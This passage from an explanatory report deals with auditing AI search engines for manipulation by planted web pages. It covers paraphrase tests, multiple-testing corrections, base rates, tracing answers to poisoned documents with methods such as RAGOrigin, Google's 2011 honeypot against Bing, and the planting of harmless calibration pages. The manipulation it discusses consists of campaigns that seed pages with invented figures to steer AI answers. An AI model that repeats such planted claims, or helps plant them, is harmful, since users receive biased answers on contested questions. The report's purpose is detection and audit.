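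independent answers. For these rates, $n$ is about 590. With the 168 answers per version that the researchers had, the same calculation gives a power of only about one in three. They did ask about the same claims on the same engines both times, and a comparison that uses this pairing can be more sensitive.

The formula also leaves out $s$, so 590 answers to each of two wordings of one question would not be enough to show anything unusual. If $s$ is 0.10, the true chances for two harmless paraphrases typically differ by about 0.14, nearly twice the effect to be detected.

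An auditor can detect an effect this small only by averaging over many questions. Under the same assumptions, about 100 questions would be enough, with eight runs of each of two wordings per question (1,600 runs). The auditor could then show that wordings with a campaign's vocabulary get different answers on average, but couldn't identify which of the 100 questions someone has manipulated.

### Shuffling the answers

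A permutation test avoids the assumption that rates follow a normal curve. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe one that works for whole answers as well as for stance codes:

1. Collect $k$ answers to the original prompt and $k$ to the reworded one.
2. Measure how similar the original answers are to one another, and how similar they are to the answers to the reworded prompt.
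3. Calculate the difference between these two sets of similarities.
4. Pool all $2k$ answers, divide them at random into two groups of $k$, and calculate the difference again.
5. Repeat the shuffle $B$ times. If $c$ shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(1+c)/(1+B)$.

If rewording has no effect, any answer could equally well have come from either prompt, so the test shuffles answers between the prompts. It shuffles answers rather than similarity scores because scores that involve the same answer are correlated.

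For stance codes, the auditor can count every possible shuffle. In the earlier table of twenty answers, three of the five for "harm" took the disputed stance, compared with two of the fifteen for the other wordings. There are 15,504 ways to choose which five answers belong to "harm", and 1,126 of them (7%) include at least three that took the disputed stance. But the auditor had no reason to suspect "harm" before seeing the answers, so the test should count shuffles in which any of the four wordings has at least three. That happens in 29% of shuffles, so the table is very weak evidence that "harm" differs from the other wordings.

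Shuffling individual answers between wordings tests whether every wording has exactly the same chance of producing a given answer, so it repeats the mistake of setting $s$ to zero. To allow for ordinary differences between paraphrases, the auditor can treat each wording's rate as one observation and rank the rates. If the auditor names a suspicious wording in advance, and that wording is just another paraphrase, it has a one in $K$ chance of ranking first. Twenty wordings therefore cannot give a p-value below 5%, and a p-value of 1% requires at least a hundred.

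Several questions together can provide stronger evidence than one. Suppose an auditor predicts which of four wordings a campaign has targeted on each of ten questions, and the predicted wording ranks first on seven of them. A result at least this good would happen by luck about 0.35% of the time, if the questions are independent and the auditor breaks ties at random. The result would still not show why those wordings differ.

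### A model with questions and wordings

A hierarchical model analyses all the questions at once and estimates the ordinary spread as part of the same calculation. One version, for wording $k$ of question $q$, is

$$\log\frac{p_{qk}}{1-p_{qk}}=\mu+a_q+b_{qk}+\delta\,t_{qk}.$$

Here $\mu$ sets the overall level. The random effect $a_q$ accounts for the disputed stance being more common on some questions than others, and $b_{qk}$ accounts for ordinary differences between wordings. Both vary around zero with spreads that the model estimates from the data. The auditor sets $t_{qk}$ to 1 for wordings that a campaign seems likely to have targeted and to 0 for the rest, so $\delta$ measures the average shift for suspected wordings. The auditor has to set these values before seeing the answers, or $\delta$ will just reflect the choice of wordings with the oddest answers. The logarithm keeps every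 probability between 0 and 1.

Leaving out $b_{qk}$ would bring back the error of the two-wording test. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) connects such omissions to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology, in which researchers treat a sample of items as the whole set of interest.

The model also pulls extreme results from a few runs towards those of other wordings. With the illustrative values above, a wording with seven "for" answers out of eight has an observed rate of 88%, but its estimated true chance is only about 46%, because ordinary wordings rarely have a true chance near 88%. This protects against false alarms, but it also makes a manipulated wording look more ordinary. An auditor should therefore use the model to judge how surprising seven "for" answers would be from an ordinary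 wording, and should not treat the 46% as proof that the wording is normal.

The spread between wordings can be large on one measure and small on another. Haase and colleagues gave twelve models ten prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle, a hundred times each. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas but only 4% of the variance in their number. Some prompts added an example or a persona, so neither figure measures the effect of paraphrase alone.

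In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the overall score, while the choice of judge accounted for 44%. An auditor who uses one model to code stance may therefore gain more from adding a second model than from adding runs. Messing recommends a small pilot study to identify the main sources of variance before spending the whole budget.

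Kishore's simulation supports adding more wordings rather than more repeats. Going from one run to five raised a reliability coefficient, where 1 is perfect, from 0.74 to 0.78, while going from one prompt to four raised it to 0.84. But Kishore wanted a reliable average over prompts. An auditor who suspects one wording also needs enough runs of that wording, and so might sensibly run it more often than the others.

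### Two run budgets for AI search

Two papers from 2026 advise companies on how often to query AI search engines to measure their own visibility. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put 32 German-language questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity from servers in Switzerland. They recommend at least seven runs per prompt per day to measure how often a brand appears, eight to measure sources, and a rolling average over two to four weeks.

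Those run counts are too low for the precision the paper claims. The researchers collected ten runs per prompt, drew smaller samples from those ten without replacement, and measured how much the samples varied. Samples of eight vary little because each leaves out only two of the ten runs. The paper acknowledges that its standard errors are therefore lower bounds. It reports 0.370 for one run and 0.062 for eight, but eight fresh, independent runs would give about $0.370/\sqrt8$, or 0.13, roughly twice the reported figure. The paper reports an error below 0.10 at seven runs, but reaching that with independent runs would take at least 14.

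The long observation windows have a similar problem. The paper gives a standard error of 0.033 for a 28-day average, but each series covered only 40 to 46 days, so the 28-day windows overlapped heavily. If the days were independent, the standard error would be about 0.06. A long window can also hide manipulation. If a planted page begins to affect answers halfway through the 28 days, the average shows only half of its effect.

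For *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) collected answers to 200 queries on each of three consumer topics from Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI's SearchGPT, once a day for nine days. Sielinski measured uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the collected answers, with replacement, and recalculates the result. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much the result could have varied. In one sample, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of SearchGPT's citations on running gear (95% interval roughly 5.5% to 12.5%), and Runner's World received about 6.0% (roughly 4.0% to 8.0%).

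The paper concludes from such overlaps that the websites are statistically indistinguishable, but two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap somewhat. An auditor should instead bootstrap the difference between two wordings and check whether the interval for that difference includes zero.

The number of queries needed depended on the engine and the measure. For a website's share of all citations, an interval five percentage points wide required about 40 to 50 queries on Gemini, 100 on Perplexity and at least 150 on SearchGPT. The share of answers that cite a website at all is closer to what an auditor measures. For that share, an interval fifteen points wide required 60 to 80 queries on SearchGPT, 100 to 140 on Perplexity and 140 to 150 on Gemini.

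These were mostly different queries on one topic, so the figures do not count repeated runs of a single wording. Still, the simple formula gives a similar number. Estimating a 30% rate with an interval 15 points wide takes about 143 independent runs. With eight runs, the interval is more than 60 points wide.

On SearchGPT, the intervals sometimes narrowed and then widened again as Sielinski added queries. Sielinski therefore advises fixing the number of queries in advance instead of stopping once an interval looks narrow enough. Stopping early is an even bigger problem for an auditor testing for a gap. If the auditor checks for significance at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of runs and stops at the first positive result, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14%.

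### Runs on the same day

All the sample sizes so far assume that runs are independent. Runs on the same day may share an index update or a temporary experiment on users, so an unusual result on one run may recur on the next. If any two runs of a wording have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ runs contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.1, 50 runs are worth about 8.5.

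In Sielinski's data, National Geographic's share of Gemini's citations on bird feeders was 3.2% on the first day, with a bootstrap interval of 2.4% to 4.2%, and close to zero on the other eight days. The interval was computed by resampling answers from one day, so it couldn't reflect how much the next day would differ. An auditor who had tested one wording on the first day and another on the second could easily have mistaken this change for an effect of wording.

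Schulte and colleagues found little sign of such dependence in cited sources. The average Jaccard similarity, depending on the topic, was 0.32 to 0.43 for runs less than 24 hours apart and 0.34 to 0.42 for runs on consecutive days. But brand lists were less alike within 24 hours (0.33 to 0.48) than on consecutive days (0.45 to 0.59), which a shared daily influence can't explain. The two sets of runs came from separate collections, so they probably differed in other ways.

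An auditor can reduce the risk by running all the wordings each day in random order, so that most changes to the engine affect them equally. Spreading the runs over several days also helps. The auditor can then resample whole days instead of individual answers, or give the hierarchical model another random effect for each wording on each day.

### Testing many wordings and questions

Twenty wordings make 190 pairs, so an auditor who tests every pair at the 1% level should expect about two false flags on a question that nobody has manipulated. Comparing each wording with the mean of the others reduces the number of tests to 20. But an auditor who monitors 1,000 questions with 20 wordings each still runs 20,000 tests, and at the 1% level about 200 of them will flag a harmless wording.

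The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false flag at 5%, each of the 20,000 tests has to use a level of 0.00025%, which means a cut-off of about 4.6 standard deviations. According to a formula in Rauba and colleagues, going from one test to 20,000 requires about four times as many runs to keep the same power. That formula covers only chance variation between runs, so it doesn't show the correction's full effect on an audit. With $p=0.3$ and $s=0.10$, the detectable shift is 0.54 at 50 runs and 0.46 with unlimited runs. At 8 runs it would be 0.87, an impossible rise from 30% to 117%.

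A permutation test also needs enough shuffles to reach such levels. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) made 320 comparisons between variants of puzzles, each with 10,000 shuffles. It used Holm's correction, which applies the Bonferroni level to the smallest p-value and slightly more lenient levels to the rest. The strictest level was 0.05/320, or about 0.00016. With 10,000 shuffles, a p-value can be as low as 0.0001, but with 1,000, no comparison could have passed. There are only 12,870 ways to divide the answers between two wordings with eight runs each, so no number of random shuffles could justify a p-value low enough for 20,000 tests.

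False-discovery-rate control allows some false flags but limits their expected share among all the flags. The standard procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest rank $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{m}\,Q$$

and flags that test and every test with a smaller p-value. Here $Q$ is the acceptable share of false flags, such as 10%.

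The following table compares the methods on an invented audit of 20,000 wordings, in which manipulation has raised the rate for 100 of them by 0.5. Each wording is run 50 times, with $p=0.3$ and $s=0.10$ as before, and the tests check only for increases.

| Method | Manipulated wordings flagged (of 100) | Harmless wordings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% level for each test | 97 | 199 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 81 | 9 |
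| Bonferroni at 5% | 36 | 0.05 on average |

False-discovery-rate control seems better suited to choosing wordings for further investigation, since finding 45 more manipulated wordings is worth the extra work of checking nine harmless ones. Bonferroni or Holm makes more sense when the auditor plans to accuse someone publicly based on a single flag. The advantage of the more lenient method depends on how many wordings are really affected, and if none are, all of its flags are false.

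Neither correction can compensate for a wrong estimate of $s$. Suppose the true spread between paraphrases is 0.15 and the auditor uses 0.10. The Bonferroni test is meant to flag a harmless wording in about one audit in twenty, but with 50 runs per wording it would flag about nine harmless wordings in every audit. More runs would increase that number.

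## From a suspicious gap to evidence of manipulation

Even a good test will produce mostly false alarms if campaigns target few questions. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 contested questions, and campaigns have targeted ten of them. The test flags 60% of the targeted questions and 5% of the others. It will flag about 6 targeted questions and 50 untargeted ones, so about 11% of the flags are right. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% would raise that share to 38%. Catching all ten targeted questions, with the false-positive rate still at 5%, would raise it only to 17%.

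People who guard computer networks have the same problem. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a small installation that logs a million events a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson expected staff to respond by ignoring every alarm. Journalists and AI companies would probably ignore an auditor's flags too if most of them were false.

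The calculation depends heavily on how many questions campaigns have targeted, which nobody knows. The next table shows the share of flags that would be correct, assuming the test still catches 60% of targeted questions.

| Questions targeted | Flags that are right (5% false positives) | Flags that are right (1% false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 38% |
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 87% |

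The number of flags barely helps an auditor choose between the rows. At the 5% rate, an audit of 1,000 untouched questions would produce 50 flags on average, and one with ten targeted questions would produce about 56, but the count typically varies by about seven through chance. An auditor can still improve the odds that a flag reflects manipulation by focusing on questions where someone has money or votes to gain, since cloaked websites were also more often spam when the query was commercially valuable.

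### Combining evidence

Odds make it easier to add further evidence. If $T$ means that someone targeted the question and $E$ is a new piece of evidence, then

$$\text{odds of }T\text{ after }E=\text{odds of }T\text{ before}\times\frac{P(E\mid T)}{P(E\mid\text{not }T)}.$$

If ten questions in 1,000 are targeted, the odds that a given question is targeted start at 1 to 99. A flag is 12 times as likely for a targeted question as for an innocent one (60% divided by 5%). This likelihood ratio of 12 raises the odds to 12 to 99, a probability of about 11%. If two further checks are independent and each have a likelihood ratio of 10, the first raises the probability to 55% and the second to 92%.

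The auditor also has to count failed checks. If 90% of targeted questions and 9% of innocent ones would pass a check, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 10 and a failure has a ratio of about 0.11. A failure would lower the probability that a flagged question was targeted from 11% to just over 1%.

In practice, checks for manipulation are seldom independent. Suppose a local newspaper publishes an honest article titled "Do congestion charges harm small shops?" An engine finds it only when the question uses the word "harm", and the answer changes. The auditor then finds that one page appears only under that wording, and that removing it removes the gap. All the checks succeed because the article's title matches the question's wording, which can happen without any manipulation.

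Suppose that 9% of all innocent questions would pass a check, but 60% of innocent questions that the test has flagged would. The ratio for a flagged question is then 1.5 instead of 10, and two such checks raise the probability from 11% to 21% instead of to 92%. The auditor can estimate the correct ratio by running the same checks on control questions that the test has flagged. If most of these false alarms also pass, the check adds little evidence.

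### Looking for the page

The easiest check is to repeat the comparison with fresh runs. Many flagged gaps were extreme partly by luck and will tend to shrink. Gaps caused by ordinary differences between paraphrases will remain, as will gaps caused by planted content.

If the gap persists, the auditor can look for pages that the engine cites mainly under the wording that produced the different answers. For example, it might cite a campaign's page in 15 of 20 runs for "harm" and in 2 of 60 runs across three other wordings. If 13 of the 17 answers that cite the page say that charges hurt shops, compared with 9 of the other 63, the page becomes a plausible cause. This comparison takes many runs because an engine's sources vary even when the question stays the same, so every wording will have some pages that are cited only under it.

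A distinctive false detail, like those Guerra and colleagues put in their planted pages, is better evidence than a link. If an auditor found the same invented number of shop closures in an answer and on only one website, that would strongly suggest the number came from the website, unless the website had copied it from the AI answer.

A page that accompanies the odd answers may not have caused them, because the search query that found it may also have found other hostile pages. The direct test is to run the same question with and without the suspect page. The company that operates the engine could block the page in a randomly chosen half of the runs. An outsider can give the cited pages to a model through its API and leave out the suspect one, but this tests only the writing of the answer, and it leaves out any pages the engine used but didn't cite. Telling the engine to ignore the page is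 a poor substitute because the instruction changes the prompt and draws attention to the page.

Removing one page can also give a misleading result. If two websites carry the campaign's figure, removing either one may change nothing because the other is enough, so the auditor should also try removing all the pages that carry it together. The engine may also replace a removed page with one that changes the answer in some other way. Swapping the suspect page for a copy that lacks only the disputed claim avoids this, much as Gadey and colleagues swapped planted code for safe versions.

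### Tracing an answer to its documents

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGOrigin, a method that automates the search for planted texts in systems that answer from a document database. It starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported.

1. It ranks every text in the database by similarity to the question.
2. It has the model answer from the top five texts alone, then from the next five, and so on. It stops once half of these groups have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. All the texts it has tried become candidates.
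3. It scores each candidate on its similarity to the question, on how well a small language model can predict the question from the text, and on how well that model can predict the wrong answer from the text and the question.
4. It puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them. A clustering algorithm then divides the candidates into two groups, and RAGOrigin labels the higher-scoring group as planted.

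On two sets of questions and nine kinds of attack, RAGOrigin classified 97% to 100% of candidate texts correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 3% of the honest texts and missed almost none of the planted ones. Rewording the user's question barely changed these results. Accuracy was also close to perfect on open-ended questions that call for long explanations, and these questions are closer to what people ask an AI search engine. Two general methods for attributing an answer to its sources were only 53% to 76% accurate on the question set taken from Google searches.

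RAGOrigin needs the full document database and the system's own retrieval software, so the operator of an AI search engine would have to run it, not an outside auditor who has only the answer and its links. On a machine with eight graphics processors, it takes about two seconds and costs less than a tenth of a cent per answer, so neither time nor cost is an obstacle.

The high accuracy also doesn't show that RAGOrigin can detect whether manipulation took place. In the main tests, every wrong answer came from a successful attack. A rival detector that flagged nothing still classified 50% to 64% of the candidate texts for the Google questions correctly, which implies that roughly 36% to 50% of them were planted. Because the clustering step always produces a higher-scoring group, RAGOrigin would presumably label an article written in good faith as planted if that article had caused the answer.

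Zhang and colleagues separately check for mistakes that the model makes from memory by asking it the question without any documents and seeing if it gives the same wrong answer. This check recognised 97% of the wrong answers that arose without an attack. But if the model had repeated an honest mistake from an article, the error would usually disappear when the documents were removed, and the check would leave the article under suspicion.

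Users don't agree on which answers to a contested question are wrong, so they have no clear error to report. The operator could still trace one specific statement, such as the figure for shop closures, to its source and let people judge whether that source was honest.

### Dates, other engines and copied text

An auditor who has run the same questions every day can compare the date the answers shifted with the publication dates of suspect pages. This rules out any page published after the shift as its cause. A page published shortly before the shift might have caused it, since engines in the experiment by Liu and colleagues took between one day and more than five days to cite new posts.

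A matching date is stronger evidence when people rarely write about the subject. Suppose the auditor searches for relevant pages published in the week before the shift. If such pages appear at random about once a week, there is a 63% chance of finding at least one by coincidence, so finding one can multiply the odds of manipulation by no more than 1.6. If they appear about once a year, the chance is about 2%, and finding one could multiply the odds by up to about 50. Publishers can put any date they like on a page, so an archived copy is more reliable evidence of when it was online.

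The engine itself may also have changed that week. The auditor can allow for this by subtracting the change in the answers to the other wordings. If the share of hostile answers rises from 30% to 70% for "harm" and from 30% to 45% for the other wordings, 25 percentage points of the rise are specific to "harm". The subtraction requires answers from before the campaign. An auditor who starts later may mistake manipulated answers for normal ones. Axelsson describes a similar weakness in systems that look for unusual activity, since an attacker may be able to train them to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

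Finding the same shift on other engines helps rule out a temporary experiment or fault at one company, but it is much weaker evidence of planting, because an honest page can affect several engines too. Some engines also share an index. Mintz (2011) noted in *Google accuses Microsoft's Bing of 'cheating, copying' search results* that Microsoft's technology powered Yahoo's searches in five countries, so agreement between Bing and Yahoo there would have counted as little more than one result. Failing to reproduce the shift isn't strong evidence of innocence either, because Gemini and ChatGPT used the same planted pages at very different rates in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues.

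Shared ownership and copied text are more useful for finding out who is responsible. If ten websites appeared in the same week, under one owner, with the same paragraph about shop closures, it would be hard to explain them as independent reporting. But newspapers also print the same agency stories and press releases, and one publisher may own dozens of local papers. Even the operators of an obvious network may not have been writing for AI engines, as the dispute over the Pravda network shows.

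### Google's trap for Bing

In a positive control, the investigator deliberately creates an effect to learn whether a method can detect it. Google used a related idea when it suspected that Bing was copying its search results. Search Engine Land's *Google*, the article that broke the story in February 2011, describes how the suspicion began with misspellings. When someone searched for "torsoraphy", Google corrected the word to "tarsorrhaphy", a medical procedure, and returned the Wikipedia page about it. Bing didn't correct the spelling but still put the same page first. In October 2010 Google also noticed that Bing's top ten results had become more like its own.

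These similarities could have been innocent, because both companies were trying to find the best page. Google therefore created about 100 queries that hardly anyone would type, such as "hiybbprqag". Both engines returned either nothing or a few poor matches for them. Google then wrote code to force an unrelated page to the top of its own results for each query. From December 17, about 20 engineers searched for the queries at home in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, with its Suggested Sites feature and the Bing toolbar switched on, and clicked on the top results. By December 31, some of the forced pages had appeared on Bing.

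Only about 7 to 9 of the 100 traps worked, which is a poor detection rate. The likelihood ratio was still very large, because without information from Google's results, Bing had practically no reason to return the chosen page for even one of these queries. An auditor comparing paraphrases has weaker evidence, because honest pages can easily produce the same gap between answers as manipulation does.

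Both companies accepted that clicks on Google's results could influence Bing, but they disagreed about whether this was copying. Harry Shum of Bing said in Search Engine Land's *Bing*, "We're not copying but watching users." In Bing's *Setting the record straight* (2011), the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi also denied copying and said that Bing used anonymous click data as one of more than a thousand inputs. He called Google's experiment a "honeypot" attack and likened it to click fraud.

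In *My thoughts on this week's debate*, Cutts acknowledged that Bing might collect clicks from all websites in the same way, with no code aimed at Google. As evidence against this, he cited a Microsoft research paper on spelling correction. Its researchers had extracted about three million corrections from browser logs by decoding search engines' web addresses. That suggests Microsoft researchers had deliberately mined Google's corrections, but not that Bing's ranking system did the same. A commenter on Cutts's post suggested that, as a further control, Google could have put made-up words on ordinary websites, clicked on links there, and checked whether Bing learned those too. If it had, general click collection would have been enough to explain the result.

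The traps also couldn't show how much Google's results influenced Bing on ordinary searches, where Bing had plenty of other information. Cutts said Google suspected a much wider effect and chose rare queries because they were the easiest to test.

### What harmless planted pages could calibrate

Auditors could measure how often their test works by planting pages themselves. An auditor might choose 40 questions on minor subjects, write four paraphrases of each, and create a new page targeting one of the four, picked at random. A colleague who doesn't know which wording was picked would then run the test.

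If the colleague identified the right wording for 24 of the 40 questions, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 74%. The false-positive rate is harder to measure precisely. Even if the test flagged none of 40 untouched questions, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 untouched questions with no false flags. The effort is worthwhile because the false-positive rate mattered more than the detection rate in the example at the start of this section.

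If the subject is an invented name, there may be no gap to detect, because every wording of the question has to include that name. A real subject avoids this problem, but the page may then reach people who want genuine information. The auditor could keep from misleading them by publishing only accurate pages, each with a distinctive, traceable detail, such as the result of a small survey the auditor carried out.

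Detection rates from minor subjects would probably be too high for a question like the congestion charge, where many more pages compete. The test pages might also break Google's rules against manipulating AI answers, and Mehdi's reaction in 2011 suggests that other companies might object. It would be sensible to get the operator's agreement first and to remove the test pages afterwards.

### Wording, cause and intention

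An auditor who finds a gap might draw any of three conclusions:

- **The wording matters.** Answers to "harm" differ from answers to the other paraphrases by more than ordinary variation can explain. Repeated runs and good controls can establish this without any knowledge of the web pages involved.
- **A particular page caused the shift.** The gap disappears when the engine loses access to the page and returns when the page does. Timing and distinctive details can support this conclusion, but they can't replace the removal test.
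- **Someone intended the shift.** A person published or altered the page in order to change what the engine tells people.

Showing that someone intended to manipulate the answer requires evidence from outside the engine. A contract with a marketing firm that lists the exact question would be strong evidence, as would messages about which wording to target or records of repeated tests on AI engines. A page that copies the question into its title and contains an invented figure is suggestive, but its author may only have wanted to persuade human readers. Evidence of who benefits is weaker still, because opponents of the congestion charge gain from a hostile answer whether or not they helped produce it.

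Each step adds uncertainty. Suppose the auditor is 90% sure that the wording matters. If it does, the auditor is 80% sure that a particular page is the cause, and if that page is the cause, 50% sure that someone meant to influence the engine. The probability that all three are true is 36%. The auditor could reasonably publish the finding about wording but would have too little evidence to accuse anyone.

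### What outsiders may inspect

Most auditors can see an engine's answers, some of its links, and whatever is public on the web. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, studied how Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini handled questions about the 2024 European and US elections in ten languages. They note that companies rarely offer researchers an API for this kind of work, which leaves typing prompts by hand or building software to collect answers from the website. They recommend a clean browser, a private window and a new conversation for each prompt when testing by hand. They kept the browser settings and internet address the same in their automated tests.

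They also changed one element of a prompt at a time, for example replacing "EU election" with "US election", and submitted each version several times to see which ones the chatbot refused to answer. This can show that a word affects whether the chatbot refuses, but not which pages the engine read and left out of its links, or where it ranked them.

Researchers in the European Union may soon be able to request more data. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (European Commission: *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, the designation subjects ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users, to duties that include risk assessments, independent audits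 and access to data. The Act gives newly designated services four months to comply, so these duties should apply from around the end of 2026.

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways researchers can get data under Article 40 of the Act. They can apply directly to a company for data that is already publicly accessible. Vetted researchers can request more, and since October 29, 2025 this has included data that companies had not previously made available, according to the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025).

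The most useful data for an audit by rewording would be the queries the engine generated in each run, all the pages it retrieved, and the dates it first indexed them. These data would help researchers tell whether the user's wording affected the search or the way the engine wrote its answer. A right to data may not include a right to run experiments, so researchers might still need the company's cooperation to remove a page and run the question again.

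The vetted route is also narrow. Applicants must belong to independent scientific institutions and have no commercial ties, according to the Polish regulator UKE's *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data* (2025). That would exclude many journalists and any firm that sells AI visibility services. The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU, which probably rules out a complaint about one brand of wristband. These risks include risks to elections and public debate, so a study of manipulated answers before a referendum would probably qualify.

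### The harm of a false accusation

If an auditor publicly accused someone over every flag in the opening example, about eight in nine accusations would be false. A shopkeepers' association that had published an honest page could lose its reputation, and a search company might rank the association's website lower. In a political dispute, the accusation would also help the other side.

A simple rule can take this harm into account. Let $H$ be the harm of accusing an innocent publisher and $B$ the benefit of exposing a real manipulator. An accusation does more good than harm on average only if the probability that it is true exceeds

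$$\frac{H}{H+B}.$$

If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the auditor needs to be more than 90% sure before accusing anyone. The 92% from the flag and two independent checks is just enough. But that figure is correct only if campaigns target one question in 100. If they target one in 1,000, the same evidence gives only 55%.

Manipulators could also exploit the process. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could falsely report good answers as bad to get honest documents removed, and they recommend that a person verify such reports. In a dispute over a congestion charge, each side has a reason to report the other's pages. One side might even publish a crude page in the other's name and wait for an auditor to find it.

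The auditor should therefore ask the publisher for an explanation before naming it, and release the prompts, dates and answers so that others can repeat the test. The published claim should go no further than the evidence. For example, the auditor could write, "The engine took the campaign's side in 41 of 50 answers to this wording and in about 30% of answers to the others, and it cited this page in most of the 41." Others can check that claim, and it doesn't accuse the page's author of anything.
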